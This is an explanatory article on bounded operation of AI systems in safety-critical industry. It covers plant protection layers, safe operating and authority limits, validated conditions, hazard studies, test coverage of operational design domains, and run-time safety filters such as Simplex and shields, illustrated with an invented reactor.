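# Bounded operation of AI systems in safety-critical industry

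## Operating limits in an industrial plant and where AI fits

In bounded operation, an industrial AI system adjusts real equipment, but only within limits that engineers have set beforehand. Together, these limits form its operating envelope. The AI might set the temperature of a chemical reactor, the load on a gas turbine or the speed of the pumps in a waterworks. Separate equipment is in place in case the AI or the plant malfunctions.

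An industry is safety-critical if a failure of its equipment can kill or injure people, or seriously damage property or the environment. Examples include oil refining, chemicals, power generation, aviation, shipping and rail. Engineers call the computers and networks that monitor and control the physical equipment "operational technology", and they cannot treat it like office software. NIST, the US standards institute, notes in its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) that operators often have to plan outages days or weeks ahead, that rebooting may not be an option, and that components typically stay in service for 10 to 15 years. A controller therefore has little opportunity to learn by making mistakes on the plant itself.

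### The control loop

A household thermostat has all the parts of an industrial control loop. A sensor measures the room temperature. A controller compares the measurement with the set point, the temperature the occupant asked for, and an actuator switches the boiler on or off. As the room warms, the measurement changes and the controller compares it with the set point again. An industrial controller works the same way but can usually make finer adjustments, such as holding a steam valve 43% open.

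A thermostat's feedback loop corrects for things nobody predicted, such as an open window, while a heater on a timer runs the same way whatever the weather. Control engineers call the thermostat "closed loop" and the timer "open loop". In manual mode, a person makes all the adjustments.

Control loops can also be layered. A programme that turns the thermostat down at night changes only the target temperature, or set point, and the thermostat still controls the boiler. Large plants use this arrangement throughout, with a supervisory controller sending set points to many local controllers, each of which moves its own valve or motor. According to NIST, the cycle times of these loops range from milliseconds to minutes.

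### The layers of a plant

A hypothetical steam-heated reactor normally runs between 155 and 170 °C, and its owners no longer consider it safe above 180 °C.

The bottom layer consists of sensors and valves, such as a temperature probe in the vessel and a control valve on the steam line. Above them, a basic controller reads the probe and moves the valve to hold the temperature at its set point. This controller is usually a programmable logic controller (a small rugged computer) or part of a distributed control system, which runs many such control loops across a site. In the next layer, supervisory optimisation, software calculates which set point would give the most product for the least steam and sends it to the controller.

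The remaining layers exist for when these fail. HSE's *Control systems*, guidance from Britain's workplace safety regulator, distinguishes normal operating limits, within which ordinary process control keeps the plant, from safe operating limits, beyond which a hazard begins. The alarm for the normal limits sounds at 172 °C, a little above the usual range, when an operator still has time to act. The trip for the safe limits shuts off the steam automatically at 177 °C, and it should not reset itself afterwards without good justification. In many plants, the trips belong to a safety instrumented system, which has its own sensors, logic and valves.

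HSE also describes interlocks, which people easily confuse with trips. A trip reacts to the state of the plant, while an interlock blocks a command that could start a hazard, such as opening the steam valve while the vessel is empty. It blocks the command whether it came from an operator or an automatic controller, so it also applies to an AI system without being redesigned.

The last layers of protection are physical devices. A relief valve opens when pressure overcomes its spring, and a rupture disk is a thin plate that bursts at a chosen pressure. The equipment may also have a wall around it, called a bund or dike, to hold spills. ABB's *Essentials of Safety Instrumented Systems*, a manufacturer's guide, puts the layers in the same order, from process design and normal operation through operator intervention and automatic shutdown to relief devices and dikes.

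A plant with a serious hazard needs more layers of protection than a control system and an operator responding to alarms. By HSE's figures, a designer may claim no better than one failure in 100,000 hours, or about eleven years of continuous running, for a control system without a safety rating. An operator responding to an alarm in a well-designed system is typically assumed to respond wrongly one time in ten. If the two fail independently, a plant with only these layers will have a failure that nobody catches about once in 110 years. That rate may be tolerable if the result is spoiled product, but not if a vessel could kill the workers on shift, particularly for a company that owns fifty such vessels.

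The arithmetic also holds only if the layers are switched on. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE, 2019) described an accident in which they were not. Pressure control was in manual mode so that an operator could add pressure to push a slurry through the system before it solidified. The high-pressure interlock was bypassed, and staff had disabled the relief valves because they had leaked after earlier openings. A vessel ruptured, and the blast and hot caustic liquid injured 29 people. Bypassing safeguards to keep production going was common at the site. No AI was involved, but people under production pressure can also remove the limits meant to keep an AI system safe.

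### The Purdue levels and where AI sits today

Engineers have a second way of dividing up a plant, the Purdue model, which Theodore J. Williams and a consortium of companies and Purdue University developed in the 1990s. It sorts computers and networks by their distance from the physical process. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency wrote with partner agencies at home and in six other countries, gives examples of established and potential AI uses at each level:

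| Purdue level | What sits there | Examples of AI use from CISA |
|---|---|---|
| 0, field devices | Sensors, valves, motors | Source of data for training models |
| 1, local controllers | Programmable logic controllers, remote terminal units | Small pre-trained models that spot anomalies, balance loads or help hold a known safe state |
| 2, local supervision | Distributed control systems, operators' screens | Early signs of equipment trouble, with an alert to the operator |
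| 3, site-wide supervision | Production management systems, data archives | Maintenance forecasts, recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5, business networks | Office and company systems | Language models and agents for workflow; analysis of exported plant data |

The levels do not correspond exactly to the protective layers. Basic control is at level 1, and supervisory optimisation usually runs at level 2 or 3. A trip system acts late in the sequence, but it has its own field devices and logic close to the process. A spring-loaded relief valve is not connected to the network, which is a major advantage.

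In most of the uses in the table, the AI monitors or advises. *Why Protecting the AI Is Not the Same as Protecting the Process* (Koelemij, 2026) likewise reports that in most current industrial applications the AI observes, analyses and recommends, while an operator, engineer or manager decides. This is the judgement of a consultant with more than 45 years in process automation rather than a count of applications.

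The nearest thing to a count is *Understanding How Industry Uses AI in HSE-Regulated Sectors* (2025), in which HSE scientists Chambers, Anderson and colleagues collected 247 uses of AI across 14 sectors, partly from HSE staff and partly through an anonymous survey in late 2024. The main areas were maintenance, safety management, control of equipment and processes, and cameras that monitor the workplace. One respondent used GPT-4 to draft safety documents, had managers check the output, and kept the model away from high-risk operations. The evidence is limited because the survey is now two years old and its respondents were self-selected and came mainly through LinkedIn. The control category is also very broad. Safety+Health's *British agency report looks at AI in safety and health* lists autonomous vehicles, robots, machinery, industrial processes and data analytics under it, so the data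 don't show how many of the 247 systems send commands to a process plant.

The main difference between these uses is whether a person stands between the AI's output and the equipment. In advisory use, the AI recommends 163 °C and an operator decides whether to enter it. In closed-loop use, the number goes straight to the controller. ("Closed-loop" here describes the AI's role, since the reactor's own temperature loop is closed in both cases.) Advisory use gives the operator a chance to refuse, but it still carries risk. Koelemij points out that recommendations shape how operators read alarms and choose targets, and Chambers and colleagues identified over-reliance as a risk.

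AI that acts in a closed loop fits most naturally in supervisory optimisation, where it adjusts set points and leaves the valves to the basic controllers. A bad set point still has to get past the basic controller, the alarms, the trips and the relief valve before it hurts anyone, whereas very few safeguards remain after a bad decision inside the trip system. Koelemij accepts AI in control if people bound it, monitor it and can override it, but he would keep it out of the protection layers. Learned models are therefore rare in the safety layer.

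### Three kinds of limit

Koelemij draws a distinction between capability, which is what an AI can do, and authority, which is what its owners allow it to influence. An AI that understands reactors perfectly and can only print reports is not much of a hazard to the reactor. So he asks what the AI can change and under which conditions it can change it. Put those two questions beside the older one of which plant states are safe at all, and the result is an operating envelope with three kinds of limit:

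- **Safe operating limits** concern the plant. They are the values of temperature, pressure, level and so on beyond which the owners no longer consider it safe to run, whoever or whatever is in control.
- **Authority limits** concern the action. They fix what the AI may change, within which range, how fast and how often.
- **Validated conditions** concern the evidence. They are the conditions in which people have tested the AI and shown that it works. In road vehicles and aviation a related document, the operational design domain, describes in writing the conditions in which an automated system is designed to operate.

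Suppose the reactor's safe operating limit is 180 °C. The AI may move the temperature set point between 155 and 168 °C, by at most 1 °C every ten minutes. Engineers tested the AI for six months, always with the same catalyst. One morning the plant switches to a new, more active catalyst, and an hour later the AI raises the set point from 160 to 161 °C.

The reactor is well below 180 °C, so it is within the safe operating limit. The new set point is in range and the step is small enough, so the change is also within the authority limit. But nobody has tested the AI with this catalyst. The catalyst may make the reaction release more heat for each degree of temperature, in which case what the AI learned about how the vessel responds is wrong by an unknown amount. The step may still be harmless, but the six months of testing no longer give any reason to think so.

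This is the easiest of the three breaches to miss, because no instrument on the reactor shows whether the AI has been tested under the current conditions. A thermometer shows how close the vessel is to 180 °C, and a line of code can compare a set point with its permitted range. If the AI had asked for 167 °C in a single step with the old catalyst, it would have broken only its authority limit, and that line of code would have caught it. To catch a change of catalyst, either a person has to remember to tell the system, or the system needs some way to detect unusual data. Validation also becomes outdated without any such event. Koelemij notes that operating conditions, data quality, process configuration, business objectives and model versions can all change after a successful test.

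### Limits on controllers before AI

Engineers were bounding controllers long before any of them learned from data. The standard industrial controller is the PID controller, short for proportional, integral and derivative. It adds up three terms: one for the present error (the gap between measurement and set point), one for the error accumulated over time, and one for how fast the error is changing. Nothing in that sum stops at a sensible value. If the vessel is cold enough, the formula will ask for a steam valve 140% open. So engineers clamp the output:

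u = min(max(v, u_min), u_max)

The value the formula computes is v, and the command the valve receives is u. If u_max is 60%, the valve never opens beyond 60%, however large the error. A similar clamp can limit how much u changes from one moment to the next. Both clamps are authority limits in the sense used above.

Even this simple clamp can make the temperature overshoot. While the clamp holds the valve at 60%, the error persists and the controller's accumulated term keeps growing. When the vessel reaches its set point, the accumulated term keeps the valve open and the temperature continues to rise. Engineers call this problem integral windup, and the solution is to stop the accumulation while the clamp is active. The problem is relevant to AI because it shows that an external limit can make a controller behave worse unless the controller's design takes the limit into account.

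Model predictive control, which oil refineries began to adopt in the 1970s, builds the limits in from the start. The controller contains a model of the process, that is, equations for how the temperature will respond to the valve. At every step it forecasts the next stretch of time, searches for the best series of valve moves, carries out only the first of them, measures again and starts over. In a simple form it solves this problem:

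minimise Σ (y_k − r)² + λ Σ (Δu_k)²

subject to u_min ≤ u_k ≤ u_max, |Δu_k| ≤ Δ_max and y_min ≤ y_k ≤ y_max

The forecast temperature at step k is y_k and the target is r. The valve opening is u_k, its change from the previous step is Δu_k, and λ measures how much the engineers want to avoid abrupt moves.

A predictive controller can prevent a limit violation that a clamp on the valve would allow. Suppose each extra 1% of valve opening warms the reactor by 1 °C after a ten-minute delay. The reactor is at 166 °C, the engineers have set the temperature limit y_max at 170 °C, and the valve has opened by 3% in the last few minutes. A clamp would let the valve open another 3%, because the opening is still within range. The predictive controller accounts for the 3 °C of warming still to come, forecasts 169 °C, and allows at most 1% more.

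If a disturbance has already pushed the reactor to 171 °C, no series of moves can immediately satisfy the temperature limit, y_max, and the search has no solution. Engineers therefore usually let the controller exceed this limit at a steep penalty and keep only the valve limits strict. In practice, the temperature limit is then a strong preference, so the plant keeps its automatic shutdowns (trips).

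Of the three kinds of limit, the bounds on u and Δu are authority limits, and the bound on y keeps the plant well inside its safe operating limits. No inequality covers the third kind, the validated conditions. With the new catalyst, each 1% of valve opening might change the temperature by 2 °C instead of 1 °C, and the real temperature could pass 170 °C while the controller's forecast stayed within every constraint. Refinery engineers handled this by hand, watching how far the forecasts drifted from the measurements, refitting the model, and switching the controller off when they stopped trusting it. They have the same job with a learned controller, but it is harder because a neural network's assumptions are much more difficult to read than those of a few equations.

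## How people set the limits

Work on the reactor's limits begins before anyone connects an AI system to it, with a study of what could go wrong.

### From hazards to safe operating limits

People often start with a hazard and operability study, or HAZOP. A team of engineers and operators divides the plant drawing into sections, such as the feed line, the steam line and the vessel, and writes down what each section should do. The team then identifies possible deviations by combining a few guide words ("no", "more", "less", "reverse") with the quantities that matter in each section. For "more temperature", the team asks how the vessel could get too hot, and for "reverse flow", it asks whether the vessel's contents could run back up the feed line. The team records the causes and consequences of each deviation, the existing safeguards and any work still to do.

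A reactor might overheat because a steam valve sticks open, a probe reads low or, once an AI system chooses the target, the set point is wrong. Suppose overheating starts a side reaction that produces gas and, above a certain temperature, heats the vessel faster than the vessel can lose heat. The pressure then rises until something breaks. Low temperatures can also be dangerous. Suppose that below 145 °C the feed stops reacting and builds up. When the temperature recovers, all of it can react at once. The reactor therefore needs a lower limit too, which an engineer thinking only about overheating could miss.

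The study identifies which variables need limits and what happens beyond them, but it usually doesn't give the values. Two process-safety consultants make this point from experience in a Chemical Processing trade article, *Process Safety Management Audits Find Confusion Common*, and refer readers to the plant's design information for the values. For the reactor, laboratory tests might show that the runaway starts at 190 °C. The owners choose 180 °C as the safe operating limit because a full-size vessel may behave differently from a laboratory sample and the probe may read a degree or two low. The trip is set at 177 °C, which leaves a 3 °C margin for the heat still in the steam jacket after the valve closes.

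In the United States, the workplace safety agency OSHA makes much of this a legal duty. Its rule 1910.119 dates from 1992 and applies mainly to sites that hold listed chemicals above threshold quantities, or at least 10,000 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes) of flammable gas or liquid. The government's online code of regulations carries the text as eCFR's *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*. It requires the employer to write down two sets of limits:

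- The process safety information must give safe upper and lower limits for such things as temperature, pressure, flow and composition, with the consequences of deviating from them, including the effects on workers' health.
- The operating procedures must give operating limits, the consequences of deviating from them, and the steps that correct or avoid a deviation.

The employer must compile the safety information before the hazard analysis, though an older plant that has lost its original technical records may reconstruct them during the analysis. The analysis team must include someone with experience of that process and someone who knows the method, and a team must revalidate the analysis at least every five years. Under OSHA guidance, a qualitative estimate of the consequences is enough, so a plant can meet that part of the rule by describing them without any calculation.

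In OSHA's terms, the reactor's 180 °C is a safe limit, and the 170 °C at the top of its normal range is an operating limit. Chemical Processing warns that companies also use the phrase "safe operating limits" for limits that are not necessarily safe limits in OSHA's sense. Before copying such a figure into an AI system's settings, an engineer should find out which kind of limit it is.

### How much the AI may change

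The next decision is which variables the AI may write to. The safest default is to let the AI read the sensors but write to nothing, with engineers opening set points to it one at a time. For example, they might give the reactor's AI control of the temperature set point and the feed rate.

Engineers can set the permitted range by working backwards from the alarm. If the basic controller overshoots its target by up to 3 °C when the feed changes, a set point of 168 °C can produce a temperature of 171 °C, just under the alarm at 172 °C. A higher maximum set point would set off alarms in normal operation, and operators who hear false alarms every day stop reacting to them. How fast the set point may change depends on how long the vessel takes to settle. If it takes about ten minutes, a limit of one degree every ten minutes lets the operator see the effect of each step before the next.

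A speed limit alone allows 48 moves in an eight-hour shift. Within that limit, the AI could switch the temperature between 160 and 161 °C all day, wearing out the steam valve, or raise it from 155 to 168 °C in about two hours. So the engineers also cap the number of moves and the total change per shift. If the AI's model of the process is wrong, it can then move the temperature only a few degrees off course before a person has to check it.

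The last limits on the AI's authority are the conditions for switching it on and off. Before the AI starts, the reactor should have run steadily for a while, its two temperature probes should agree, and every trip should be in service. Requiring the trips to be in service prevents the AI from starting with safeguards disabled, as they were in the accident that AIChE described. The temperature band for staying on should be a little wider than the band for starting, or the AI will switch on and off repeatedly at the edge.

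The table below is an illustration for this invented reactor, and its numbers have no use on a real one.

| Kind of limit | Item | Limit | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe operating limit | Reactor temperature | 145 to 180 °C | Below: unreacted feed builds up. Above: runaway reaction, vessel rupture, burns and toxic exposure |
| Safe operating limit | Reactor pressure | At most 10 bar | Vessel rupture, toxic release |
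| Authority limit | Temperature set point | 155 to 168 °C; 1 °C per 10 minutes; 12 moves and 4 °C total change per shift | Stays below the alarm; lets the vessel settle; brings a person in before a long drift |
| Authority limit | Feed rate set point | 8 to 12 tonnes an hour; at most 11 if the temperature set point is above 165 °C | The vent line cannot carry the gas from a hot vessel at full feed |
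| Authority limit | All other settings, including alarms and trips | Read only | The AI must not alter its own safeguards |
| Authority limit | Switching on | Operator's command; 30 minutes between 157 and 166 °C; probes within 2 °C; no trip bypassed | Starts from a known, steady state |
| Authority limit | Switching off | Operator's command; any alarm; temperature outside 154 to 171 °C; probes more than 3 °C apart; any trip bypassed | The assumptions behind the other limits no longer hold |
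| Validated conditions | Catalyst | Type A, in its first six months | The test used one batch for six months |
| Validated conditions | Feed moisture | 0.1 to 0.4% | Range during the test |
| Validated conditions | Plant mode | Steady running only | The test included no start-up or shutdown |

### Describing the validated conditions

The last three rows are the hardest to write because the list of conditions that might matter is open-ended. Road-vehicle engineers have put a lot of work into this problem. SAE J3016, the car industry's standard on levels of driving automation, includes weather, place, time of day, and the traffic and road features that must be present or absent in its definition of the operational design domain (ODD). A lane-keeping system's domain might be divided motorways in daylight, without heavy rain, at up to 130 km/h.

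ISO 34503, an international standard from 2023, gives such descriptions a common structure. It sorts the conditions into scenery (roads, junctions and other fixed features), environmental conditions (such as weather and light) and dynamic elements (other traffic and the vehicle's own motion). The fixed structure makes gaps easier to see because an overlooked category shows up as an empty heading. A reactor's version could list the equipment, the feed and weather, and the behaviour of neighbouring units.

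The writers also have to decide how to treat conditions the description doesn't mention. LNS Research's *Autonomous Operations*, an analyst firm's blog post, recommends assuming that every state is unsafe until someone shows otherwise. The post is opinion without test results, but the rule is sensible because a table that doesn't mention catalysts would otherwise permit all of them. The post also distinguishes familiar states from safe ones. An AI may have trained on records of an old upset at 178 °C, but that is no reason to let it run the reactor at that temperature.

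EASA, the EU's aviation regulator, applied the idea of bounded operation to machine learning in a 2024 concept paper. Developers define a concept of operations, an operational domain and a separate operational design domain (ODD) for the "AI/ML constituent", the part of the system that contains the learned model (*Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI-Based Applications Compatible to Future EASA Regulations*, 2025). Because a learned component receives its conditions as data, Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues (2023) base their description of the domain on data in *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*.

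Shipping has the clearest account of how the limits on individual functions relate to the limits on the whole system. The *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)*, from the UN's International Maritime Organization (IMO), gives each autonomous function its own operational design domain (ODD) and the ship as a whole an "operational envelope". The envelope covers the area of operation, connectivity, traffic, environmental limits and the division of tasks between people and machines. Each ODD includes maximum wind speed and wave height, foreseeable malfunctions, and what must be in place before anyone activates the function.

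Suppose fog blinds a ship's camera system. The system has left its ODD, but if radar and a remote operator can still navigate safely, the ship remains inside its envelope, and IMO classes this as a degraded state. The ship must enter a predefined fallback state only when it can't stay within its envelope. The same distinction is useful in a plant, where a reactor whose AI has left its validated conditions can keep running under its basic controller. The IMO code is still largely untried. According to *IMO MSC 111* (2026), a summary by the ship classification society DNV, it took effect on 1 July 2026 as a voluntary instrument for cargo ships, and a mandatory version will come in 2032 at the earliest.

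### Comparing the data with the declared domain

A declared domain is unverified until someone compares it with the test data. The obvious check is to compare one variable at a time. The reactor's AI has a permitted set point range of 155 to 168 °C and a feed range of 8 to 12 tonnes an hour, and the engineers confirm that the data cover both ranges in full.

This check can pass while most of the domain remains untested. Suppose operators always ran the reactor cooler when the feed was fast, to spare the vent line. If each range is divided into four bands, there are 16 combinations of temperature and feed. The data may fall in only four of them, from hot and slow to cool and fast, even though every band of each variable contains plenty of points. Nobody has tested a high temperature with a fast feed. Plant records often have gaps like this because good operators avoid bad combinations. An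 AI limited only by a separate range for each variable can still run the reactor hot with a fast feed. With six variables in four bands each, there are 4,096 combinations.

Aviation researchers have measured how large the gap can be. EASA's guidance expects "coverage of the whole ODD by the test data set", but doesn't settle how to demonstrate it. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, propose a method and try it on VerticalCAS, an experimental system that advises pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. They divide each variable into intervals, or bins, and count a combination of bins as covered if at least one test point falls in it. Coverage is then a simple ratio:

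coverage = combinations with at least one test point / combinations that need testing

VerticalCAS has five variables: the height difference between the aircraft (100 bins), the vertical speed of each aircraft (32 bins apiece), the time to closest approach (60 bins) and the previous advice to the pilot (9 values). These give 55,296,000 possible combinations. The researchers reduced them to 192,000 by assuming that the other aircraft flies level and by leaving out the previous advice. Their database from earlier projects held 1.97 million rows but covered only 6,455 of these combinations, or 3.36%.

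They then removed combinations that could not physically lead to a near-collision. With ten seconds left and a maximum vertical speed of 3,200 feet a minute, an aircraft can close about 533 feet. If a near-collision means coming within 100 feet, two aircraft separated by more than 633 feet in height cannot have one in that time. Removing such cases, along with pairs of aircraft already moving apart, left 76,416 combinations. The data covered 2,001 of them, or 2.62%.

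Nobody had collected the data with coverage in mind, so the low figures are not evidence against VerticalCAS. The list of combinations with no data is more useful, because engineers can turn it into new tests. But most of the reduction in combinations came from assuming that the intruder flies level and leaving out earlier advice. Those choices keep the demonstration small, but in real traffic the other aircraft may climb, so a certification case would have to restore many of the combinations.

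The percentage also depends on the size of the bins. If one bin covered each variable's whole range, a single flight would give 100% coverage. Stefani and colleagues made their height bins slightly smaller than the height of an A320 airliner, and they argue for finer bins wherever small differences affect safety. They also state that testing a combination doesn't prove that the model behaves correctly throughout it. A single test in a bin can miss a fault that other conditions in the same bin would trigger.

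Covering every combination of conditions can use much of the testing budget on situations that will almost never occur. Software engineers have long sampled in proportion to expected use instead. But rare combinations can matter most for safety, and an estimate that one is negligible may rest on incomplete data. Stefani and colleagues therefore keep any combination whose relevance is uncertain, and would drop improbable ones only if the certification authority agrees.

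### Who may change a limit

Once the envelope is in writing, people may change it only through a set procedure called management of change. The OSHA rule in the eCFR requires one for changes to process chemicals, technology, equipment and operating procedures. Before any change, the employer must consider its technical basis, its effect on safety and health, which procedures need rewriting, how long the change will last and who must authorise it. The employer must also update the written limits, and inform and train affected workers before the changed process starts up.

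Under the rule, each employer decides who signs. On the reactor, a process engineer might propose raising the AI's ceiling from 168 to 170 °C for a two-week trial. Operations and safety staff would review the proposal, the plant manager would approve it, and the old ceiling would return automatically when the trial ended. Operators should be free to tighten a limit on the spot, since a mistake in that direction usually only reduces output. The AI should be unable to edit the table.

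The new catalyst from the earlier example would go through this procedure as a change to the process. But the review would protect the plant from an untested AI only if someone asked whether the change takes the AI outside its validated conditions, and a form designed before the AI was installed won't include that question.

It is less obvious whether a retrained model counts as a change, so the cautious course is to treat each retraining as one and repeat the tests. OSHA exempts a "replacement in kind", meaning one that satisfies the design specification, such as a new pump of the same type. The rule has no provision specific to learned models, and a supplier would have only a weak argument that a new version with the same inputs, outputs and authority limits qualifies. A pump's specification fixes the flow and pressure it must deliver, but a list of a model's inputs and outputs does not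 specify which outputs it will produce from given inputs.

IMO is more explicit about software. Its code calls for operators to re-evaluate a ship's concept of operations after hardware, software, operational or management changes, and to repeat the affected part of the risk assessment if that concept changes. In the code's example, a remote centre approved to control one ship takes on a second. The original approval may then need review, even though nothing on the first ship has changed.

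### How a written envelope goes wrong

A large plant may need hundreds of limits, and some get left out of the table. Chemical Processing describes audits in which a critical variable such as reactor temperature appeared to be missing, often because the people who wrote the table had not consulted the hazard analysis. It recommends going through the analysis line by line to check that every dangerous deviation, and every alarm or relief valve, has a matching limit. Missing limits matter more when an AI is in control, because an optimiser will push an unlisted variable wherever that improves its score, while an experienced operator may respect a limit that nobody wrote down.

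Other limits are right when engineers write them but become wrong as the equipment ages. The pressure a thin-walled cylindrical vessel can bear is roughly proportional to its wall thickness. If corrosion removes a tenth of the wall, a 10 bar limit should fall to about 9 bar, but the table will still show 10 until someone measures the wall and changes the entry. OSHA requires employers to inspect equipment and to correct any that is outside its acceptable limits, either before further use or promptly if interim measures keep operation safe. Validated conditions can also go out of date. The reactor's test covered only the catalyst's first six months, so by the seventh month the AI is working with older catalyst than any in the test.

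A limit may also have been set for reasons that have little to do with safety. The consultants note that many control-system alarms are set for product quality or ease of operation, yet some plants treat these settings as their safety limits. Suppose the reactor's normal range ends at 170 °C because the product discolours above that. When a customer accepts darker product, the sales department will ask for 176 °C, and nobody may remember whether 170 °C also protected something else. The specimen table therefore has a column of reasons. Its entries also need to be specific. The consultants found tables that listed an interlock activating as the consequence of high pressure, when the entry should have described the vessel failing and releasing its contents.

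The hardest fault to find is an interaction between parts that each work as designed. IMO calls this a systemic failure and tells assessors to look for it. Suppose a second AI runs the boiler house that supplies the reactor's steam. The reactor's AI raises its set point, the steam valve opens and pressure in the steam main falls. The boiler AI responds by raising the pressure, which pushes more steam through the open valve, and the reactor overshoots. Both systems have stayed within their authority limits. A HAZOP can miss this because it normally examines one section and one deviation at a time.

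*Ensuring Safe Physical AI in Urban Mobility via Hazard-Informed Synthesized Envelopes* (Odinokov and Yavorskiy, 2026) proposes generating simulated scenarios for street robots and vehicles around known hazards, from comfortable situations to ones close to the limit, and training a model to estimate the remaining margin. The paper reports no experimental results yet. Because the scenarios start from hazards that people have already listed, the method is better suited to exploring a known danger than to finding one missing from the list.

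## How each action is checked before it reaches the equipment

Run-time assurance applies the written limits to every action the AI proposes while the plant is running. Engineers place a component called a safety filter between the AI and the equipment. In each control cycle, the filter receives the plant's measured state and the AI's proposed action, then passes the action on, alters it or replaces it. According to Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, the filter must keep the plant within its limits and, where several actions would do so, output the one closest to what the main controller, here the AI, proposed.

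The filter does not depend on how the AI works. Hobbs and colleagues point out that verifying the filter therefore gets no harder as the AI grows more complex, and that engineers need not repeat the work when the AI changes. This makes retraining less of a problem, because a new version of the AI behind the same filter still can't break the limits the filter enforces. The new version can still run the plant badly within those limits, so Hobbs and colleagues treat a filter as an addition to testing the AI. They also advise against using a filter where a simple controller could do the job, because a filter adds cost, components that can fail and openings for an attacker.

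### What clipping misses

The simplest filter is a clamp. As the earlier steam-valve example showed, it takes no account of heat still on its way. An invented vessel, simpler than the reactor used so far, will serve to compare it with better filters:

- A trip shuts the vessel down above 180 °C.
- Full heat raises the temperature by 2 °C a minute.
- After the heater cuts off, heat left in the jacket raises the temperature by another 6 °C.
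- The sensor can be wrong by 1 °C in either direction.
- The AI may set the heater anywhere from 0 to 100%.

Suppose the vessel is at 170 °C and the AI asks for full heat. The command is within range, so the clamp passes it. Three minutes later the vessel is at 176 °C, still below the trip, but it is already too late, because heat stored in the jacket will raise the vessel to 182 °C even if an operator cuts the heat at that moment. A limit on how fast the heater setting may change wouldn't have helped, because the heater could have been at 100% since the start of the batch.

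### Recoverable states

A better filter has to ask where a command leads, and whether the plant can still get back from there.

Hobbs and colleagues distinguish two sets of states. The allowed set contains every state that breaks no limit at present. The recoverable set, which they call the safe set, is the part of the allowed set from which a fallback controller can keep the plant within its limits from then on. In symbols, with C_S for the recoverable set and x(t) for the state at time t:

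if x(t₀) is in C_S, then x(t) is in C_S for all t ≥ t₀

Their example of the difference is a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour. The car hasn't hit anything, so its state is allowed, but it can't stop in time. For a car that brakes at a constant rate a, at distance d from the wall, the highest recoverable speed is √(2ad). If the car brakes at 5 m/s² and is 40 metres from the wall, that speed is 20 metres a second, or 72 km/h.

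For the vessel, the fallback is to turn the heater off. After that, the jacket can heat the vessel by at most another 6 °C, and the sensor can be off by up to 1 °C, so any reading up to 173 °C is recoverable. At 176 °C with a hot jacket, the vessel is in the allowed set but outside the recoverable set.

The recoverable set depends on the fallback. A cooling coil would enlarge the set, because the vessel could then recover from higher temperatures. The fallback must also end in a safe state. A car can stop, and Hobbs and colleagues give the examples of an aeroplane circling and a spacecraft in a safe orbit. The fallback for the reactor in the earlier examples would have to stop the feed as well as turn off the heat, because unreacted feed builds up below 145 °C.

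Engineers can calculate the recoverable set in advance, which makes later checks fast. But the calculation becomes intractable when many variables interact, and the usual methods may capture only a small part of the true set. Alternatively, the filter can simulate the fallback during operation, starting from the state that the AI's action would produce, and check that the simulated plant stays within limits until it reaches a small region that engineers already know to be safe. The simulation takes computing time in every cycle, and its forecast gets less reliable the further ahead it runs.

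### Simplex: switching to a trusted controller

The oldest of the four methods in this section is the Simplex architecture, which computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) describes it as a software architecture for high-assurance process-control systems. Simplex pairs an advanced controller that nobody has fully verified with a simple one that engineers trust.

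The inputs are the plant's state, the AI's proposed action and the fallback's action. The decision rule, in the form used in *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022), is short:

- If the predicted next state is recoverable, send the AI's action.
- Otherwise, send the fallback's action.

The output is always one of the two, unaltered.

The word "next" matters because the filter can't intervene between checks. If it checks the vessel every Δ minutes and the AI asks for full heat, the worst case is the present reading T, plus the sensor error, plus the heat added before the next check, plus the heat from the jacket:

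T + 1 + 2Δ + 6 ≤ 180, so T ≤ 173 − 2Δ

The filter allows full heat up to a reading of 163 °C when checks run every five minutes. Running them every minute, with nothing else changed, raises that limit to 171 °C. A check every second would raise it only to about 173 °C, because the jacket heat and the sensor error stay the same.

The main weakness in operation is the abrupt switch to the fallback. Near the limit, the vessel's heater could alternate between full heat and none. This effect, called chatter, wears out valves and switches. A common remedy is a latch, which keeps the fallback active until a separate condition is met, such as a reading below 160 °C or an operator's approval.

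Ordinary Simplex also requires engineers to prove in advance that the fallback is safe. That is easy for "heater off" but hard for a fallback that has to coordinate several moving machines. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces the advance proof with checks during operation, so the fallback can be a neural network or a complex optimiser. Hobbs and colleagues explain that the fallback only proposes escape plans. A monitor simulates each plan and accepts it if it stays within the limits and ends somewhere safe. If a later plan fails, the system follows the last one that passed.

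Mehmood and colleagues prove the architecture safe and test it in two case studies, coordinating several robots and flying groups of F-16 fighter aircraft controlled by neural networks. The networks occasionally issued unsafe commands, but the architecture prevented collisions. The proof now depends on the simulation instead of the fallback. The system must also start with a valid plan, or it will have nothing to return to if the first new plan fails.

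### Shields: rules about sequences

Some limits concern the order and timing of events, such as "once open, the valve must stay open for three seconds". A bound on a single reading cannot express such a limit. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues write these rules in temporal logic, a notation with operators for "always", "next" and "until". A computer then turns the rules into a filter called a shield. They designed the shield for reinforcement learning, in which a controller learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward.

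To build the shield, engineers supply the rules and a coarse model, or abstraction, of how the plant can respond to each action. The computer treats the problem as a game in which the shield picks an action and the plant makes the worst response the model allows. The recoverable set is again the states from which the shield can avoid a breach forever, here stored as a finite list. During operation, the shield receives the current observation and the AI's choice, and permits an action only if every response the model allows keeps the plant in that set. Depending on the design, the shield either lists the permitted actions before the AI chooses or replaces a choice that isn't permitted.

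The researchers' example is a 100-litre hot-water tank. The inflow is between 1 and 2 litres a second when the valve is open, and the outflow is between 0 and 1. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. The game has 602 states, and the computer produced the shield in under a second.

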